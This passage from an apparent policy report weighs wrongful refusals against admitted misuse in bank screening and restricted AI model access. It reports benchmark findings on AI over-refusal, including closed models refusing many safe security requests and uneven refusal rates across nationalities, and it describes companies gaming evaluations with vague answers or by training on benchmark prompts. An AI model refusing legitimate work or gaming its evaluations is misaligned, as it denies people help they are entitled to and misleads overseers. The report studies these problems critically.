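In the first section's example, losing the account cost the shopkeeper and his mother $600 a year and a crime caused $500,000 of harm, so X is about 833w. Gate B is better in the first calculation, while gate A is clearly better in the second and slightly better in the third. An evaluator who left out the mother and counted a loss of only $300 would put X at 1,667w and choose gate A in all three.

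The share of people who find another service may also differ between the gates. Suppose gate A mostly refuses people with unusual paperwork, and 90% of those it refuses soon find another bank. Gate B mostly refuses people who send money to Somalia, and only 10% of those it refuses soon find one. Gate A then leaves 400 of 4,000 honest people without a service, and gate B leaves 900 of 1,000. Gate A is better for any values of w and X, even though it refuses four times as many honest people.

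Chance could also explain the difference in admitted misusers. If the gatekeeper tried the gates on different sets of applicants, a gap of three or more would appear nearly half the time even if both gates were equally good at stopping misuse. The evaluator would therefore have strong evidence that gate A refuses more honest people but little evidence that it stops more misuse.

### What to record

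The procedure below could apply to a bank's screening model or to an AI company's rule about who may use a restricted model. Some steps come from published work and others are new proposals. The combination is also new and untested.

| Step | Bank's screening model | AI company's access rule | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Define everyone who needs the service | People who need to make payments, including those who never apply | People who defend software, including those who never apply | Published, except for people who never apply |
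| 2. List dependants | Relatives abroad, employees, people receiving aid | People who use software that a refused applicant maintains | New |
| 3. Count misuse admitted and legitimate people refused, by group | Launderers with accounts, and honest people refused or dropped | Attackers with access, and honest researchers refused | Published |
| 4. Grade the severity of each refusal | From a day's delay to unpaid rent | From a slower project to an unpatched flaw | Published in outline |
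| 5. Follow people up | Whether they found another bank, how long it took and whether an appeal worked | The same questions about another model | New as a routine step |
| 6. Estimate displacement | Crime that moves to other banks or to cash | Attacks that use open-weight models | Published for some cyberattacks |
| 7. Publish the uncertainty | A range for each figure and for the threshold | The same | Standard statistical practice |

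To reach people who never apply, an evaluator would have to survey the wider population, for example by asking 1,000 independent security researchers whether they had considered applying and what put them off.

For the third step, the evaluator needs something to compare the model with. Liu and colleagues, in their review of automated decisions in social systems, recommend asking what the organisation would do without the model. A screening model that wrongly refuses 1,000 people may look worse than a perfect model but better than a manager who would otherwise drop every customer from a country. The evaluator should also record what staff actually decide, because in one large trial in the review, caseworkers largely ignored the software's recommendations.

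*If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) notes proposals to judge interference with a person's rights by its severity, how long it lasts and whether anyone can reverse it. These criteria are a starting point for grading refusals. A two-day hold on the shopkeeper's transfer would rate as a minor harm, unless his mother's rent was due that day. The grade should also depend on who is refused. A mental-health professional told Tang and colleagues that a user who already felt hopeless might conclude that "even the AI doesn't want to help me".

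Displacement is usually hard to measure, but researchers can sometimes test it directly. *CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues, 2026) tested whether two open-weight models could write exploits for known software flaws, with and without a proof of concept, which is a small demonstration that the flaw is real. On the 27 flaws with the most dangerous proofs of concept, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash succeeded on 15 without the demonstration and 26 with it, while MiMo V2.6 Pro succeeded on 21 without it and 26 with it. If an attacker could get the demonstration nowhere else, refusing to supply it would prevent 11 exploits by someone using DeepSeek but only five by someone using MiMo.

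### Benchmarks that score both mistakes

Several AI benchmarks now measure harmful answers and over-refusal together. Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, tested 21 open-weight models and found almost no correlation between the two rates (−0.03). On one set of prompts, the Indian model Airavata refused 40.7% of harmless requests but gave harmful answers to 11.7% of harmful ones. The rates for Qwen 2.5 7B were 0.8% and 0.2%.

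So a high refusal rate is poor evidence that a model is safe, and some gatekeepers could reduce both mistakes by switching models. But because the study compares different models, it does not show that a company could loosen the filter on one model without letting through more misuse.

These benchmarks tend to grade harmful answers more carefully than wrongful refusals. *ROK-FORTRESS* (Lee, Maurya and colleagues, 2026) pairs 1,235 harmful requests, on subjects such as weapons and terrorism, with harmless requests that use similar words. It counts each harmful detail in an answer once, twice or three times, depending on how dangerous the detail is, but counts every wrongful refusal the same. Refusing a nurse who asks how to treat a poisoned patient would count against a model no more than refusing a student who asks when a chemical plant opened.

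*Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) grades refusals on a five-point scale that runs from answering directly to scolding the user or shutting down the conversation. The scale measures how blunt a refusal is, so a polite refusal to the nurse would get a better grade than a rude one to the student, even though the polite one could do far more harm.

*CyberDualEval* comes closer to the two-gate comparison. Saebo and colleagues built it from 430 known flaws and asked ten models to explain each flaw, write a proof of concept and write an exploit. Security experts graded each proof of concept from 1 to 4 by how far it would take an attacker towards a working attack. The main analysis treats explanations and proofs of concept graded 1 or 2 as safe, and everything else as risky. Five of the seven closed models refused every risky request, but they also refused between 28%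 and 62% of the safe ones. The companies' filters, rather than the models themselves, produced 99.5% of the closed models' refusals.

The researchers summarise each model with one score:

refusal quality = share of safe requests answered + share of risky requests refused − 1.

GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 got almost the same score, 0.555 and 0.554. Sol refused every risky request, while Opus answered more requests of both kinds and completed 21.6% of the risky tasks that the researchers could check. A hospital worried about attacks and a researcher trying to fix a flaw would probably disagree about which model was better.

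The score also implicitly weights the two kinds of mistake. Both gates score 0.910. Wrongly refusing one of the 99,900 legitimate applicants lowers the score by 1/99,900, while admitting one of the 100 misusers lowers it by 1/100. One admitted misuser therefore counts as much as 999 wrongful refusals, simply because there are 999 times as many legitimate applicants. *CyberDualEval* has 587 safe requests and 703 risky ones, so answering a risky request lowers the score slightly less than refusing a safe one. The score is a reasonable measure of how well a model tells safe requests from risky ones, but a company should not use it to decide how strict to be.

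Other evaluations, including many that check chatbots for bias, discard refusals and score only the remaining answers. *Refusal Is Not Scored* (Kashif, Sadek and colleagues, 2026) tested three small models with questions about American and North Korean people, many of them with mental-health conditions. In one set of prompts, Llama 3.1 refused 43 of 60 about North Koreans and 20 of 60 about Americans. Discarding the refusals hid this difference, but including them improved the score on one common measure of bias, because a polite refusal contains no biased words. Kashif and colleagues recommend publishing each group's refusal rate alongside the usual bias scores.

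Campbell and colleagues want evaluations to also measure how refusals affect a user's work. That would bring AI benchmarks closer to the fifth step, but none of the benchmarks described here measures whether refused users got help elsewhere.

### What impact assessments cover

*Article 27* of the EU's AI Act (AI Act Service Desk) requires some organisations to assess how a high-risk system will affect people's rights before they first use it. The duty covers public bodies, private providers of public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or certain kinds of insurance. They must set out which groups the system is likely to affect, the specific risks to those groups, and what they will do if something goes wrong, including how people can complain. They must also send the results to a regulator.

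This covers much of the first step and part of the fourth, but the article does not require an organisation to count the people it refuses or find out what happened to them. *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the AI Act* (2025), by the Spanish consumer group CECU, criticises the duty's limited scope and minimal procedural safeguards. The duty probably does not cover a bank's model for detecting money laundering or an AI company's rule about who may use a restricted model. The organisations it does cover have more time to comply, because the delay to the Act's high-risk rules (Council of the EU, 2026) also applies to this duty.

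Few organisations seem ready for this duty. FRA's *Assessing High-risk Artificial Intelligence* (2025) draws on 38 interviews with developers and users of AI systems and with experts, in areas such as employment and public benefits. None of the developers or users assessed risks to fundamental rights in a structured way. Most focused on data protection, technical problems, or legal and business risks. Those working on employment systems did not mention the right to work, although a hiring system can keep someone out of a job. The interviews took place before the duty applied and did not cover banking, so practice may have improved since or may differ at banks.

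ECNL's *A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)*, written with the Danish Institute for Human Rights, sets out a five-phase process that could help. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) argues that organisations should also track errors, discriminatory outcomes and complaints while a system is in use. Tracking these would supply some of the numbers a one-off assessment lacks, though complaints alone would miss many people who were refused.

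Equality impact assessments, which public bodies use to check whether a policy treats groups unfairly, are narrower. *ADAPT Centre Contribution on Implementation of the EU AI Act* (2025) points out that they examine one right or a group of related rights, while Article 27 calls for a review of all the rights a system might affect. A gate that wrongly refused 4% of every ethnic group could pass an equality assessment and still turn away 4,000 honest people. But a count of total refusals would miss harm concentrated in one group. If all 1,000 of gate B's wrongful refusals fell on one group of 5,000 people, gate B would exclude a fifth of that group and still look much better than gate A overall.

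### Who decides what a refusal is worth

Measuring w and X requires value judgements, such as whether a family's lost rent money is worse than a theft of the same amount. Even technical grades are uncertain. When experts graded proofs of concept for Saebo and colleagues, pairs of them gave the same grade only 52.5% of the time, though they agreed 82.4% of the time on whether a request was safe or risky. Hasan and Biswas used two AI models as judges, and the models' verdicts mostly matched on over-refusal but often differed on which answers were harmful.

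An evaluator can reduce this problem by publishing the threshold and letting others supply the values. In the two-gate example, the threshold ranges from 400w, if 60% of refused people find another service and no misuse moves elsewhere, to 2,000w, if nobody finds another service and half the misuse moves. In either case, someone who thinks an admitted misuser does as much harm as 5,000 wrongful refusals should choose gate A, and someone who puts the figure at 100 should choose gate B. These two people may never agree, but better evidence about what happens after a refusal could change the choice of someone whose figure falls between 400 and 2,000.

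A gatekeeper that declines to set weights still makes the judgement when it chooses a gate. If it chooses gate A, it acts as if stopping three misusers is worth 3,000 wrongful refusals, whether or not anyone has written this down. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives AI companies credit for stating in numbers how much risk they will accept, and for consulting the public or regulators about that level. It gave one company's framework zero on both.

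### Harms too rare to measure

A very small chance of catastrophe can dominate the calculation. Suppose a typical misuser does 100w of harm, but a few cause a disaster that does 10 million w. If one misuser in 1,000 causes a disaster, the average harm X is about 10,100w and gate A is much better. If one in a million does, X is about 110w and gate B is better. The two gates together admit only 13 misusers, so no one could tell from their records which estimate was right.

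The gatekeeper could deal with this by first setting a limit on the chance of catastrophe, ruling out any gate that exceeds it, and using w and X to choose among the rest. It would still need an estimate of that chance, probably from outside experts, but it would no longer decide every ordinary case by a guess about disasters. The limit makes sense for an AI model that can help design viruses, but a bank should not use it to justify refusing the shopkeeper, whose monthly transfer could not plausibly cause a disaster on that scale.

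An AI company might stretch "catastrophic" to cover any request it found awkward to allow. The evaluator should ask the company to explain specifically how a request could lead to mass harm, and should keep counting wrongful refusals even where the limit applies. If two biology filters both meet the limit, the company has no safety reason to keep the one that blocks more honest biologists.

### Gaming and privacy

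A gatekeeper that knows how an evaluator will measure it can improve its figures without helping anyone. A bank could demand documents that poor applicants lack, then record them as having withdrawn. An AI company could train its model on the benchmark's harmless prompts, or replace refusals with vague answers. *CyberDualEval* prevents one such trick by counting a request as refused when a company's filter passes it to a weaker model.

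Even honest evaluators can miscount refusals. Kashif and colleagues found that, in their second set of prompts, Llama refused prompts about North Koreans 1.76 times as often as prompts about Americans. Their original search would have put the ratio at 1.15, because it missed 20 refusals that contained "can't" with a curly apostrophe. An evaluator should publish its definition of a refusal in advance, include abandoned applications, and check the gatekeeper's figures against results from test applicants and surveys.

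Comparing groups also requires knowing who belongs to them. The 2026 amendments to the AI Act let companies process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to find and correct bias in any AI system, but only where this is strictly necessary and other data would not be enough. The company must restrict access to the data and delete it once it has corrected the bias. European data-protection authorities had asked for such narrow limits, according to the National Law Review. The amendments do not require anyone to look for bias.

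These safeguards make it harder for a bank to collect customers' ethnicity for a fairness check and then use it to refuse them. But they also forbid the bank to share the data, so an outside evaluator might have to trust the bank's own totals unless another law gave it access. The evaluator could partly avoid this problem by sending in test applicants, or by asking refused people about their background in a voluntary survey that the bank never sees. It should also withhold results for very small groups. If only six people from one country applied, a published refusal rate could reveal who was refused.

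### Who should run the evaluation

A gatekeeper that loses nothing by refusing people has little reason to pay for such an evaluation or to search hard for its own mistakes. FRA concludes that self-assessment works properly only alongside oversight by independent bodies with enough money and expertise. A bank's supervisor is independent of the bank and can demand its files, but the supervisor's examiners have the same lopsided incentives.

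It would be better to split the work. The supervisor could order the bank to hand over its records and estimate how much misuse gets through. An equality body or national human rights institution could estimate wrongful refusals and interview the people turned away. ENNHRI (2025) says Europe's national human rights institutions are particularly well placed to advise on the AI Act's impact assessments, but it represents those institutions and so has an interest in saying this. FRA warns that such bodies may lack the resources for new work. A levy on banks could fund the evaluation without letting any bank choose its own evaluator.

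AI companies' access programmes have no obvious equivalent of a bank supervisor. In the EU, the AI Office now has exclusive power to supervise many AI systems built on a general-purpose model from the same company, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). It might be able to ask OpenAI or Anthropic for application records, but its job is to enforce the AI Act, which does not clearly protect researchers who are wrongly refused access. Governments would probably need to assign oversight of these refusals by law. Until then, outside researchers could survey security professionals and follow up with those who were refused.

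Follow-up interviews need not be expensive. At $50 each, interviewing 400 randomly chosen people whom the gates had wrongly refused would cost $20,000. If all of them replied and 60% had found an equal service, the margin of error would be about five percentage points. Before allowing for displacement, the threshold would be between roughly 350w and 450w. But people who have lost a bank account may have moved or be afraid to answer. If only half replied, and 60% of those had found an equal service, the share among all 400 could be anywhere from 30% to 80%, and the threshold anywhere from 200w to 700w, so it would be worth paying more to reach the others.
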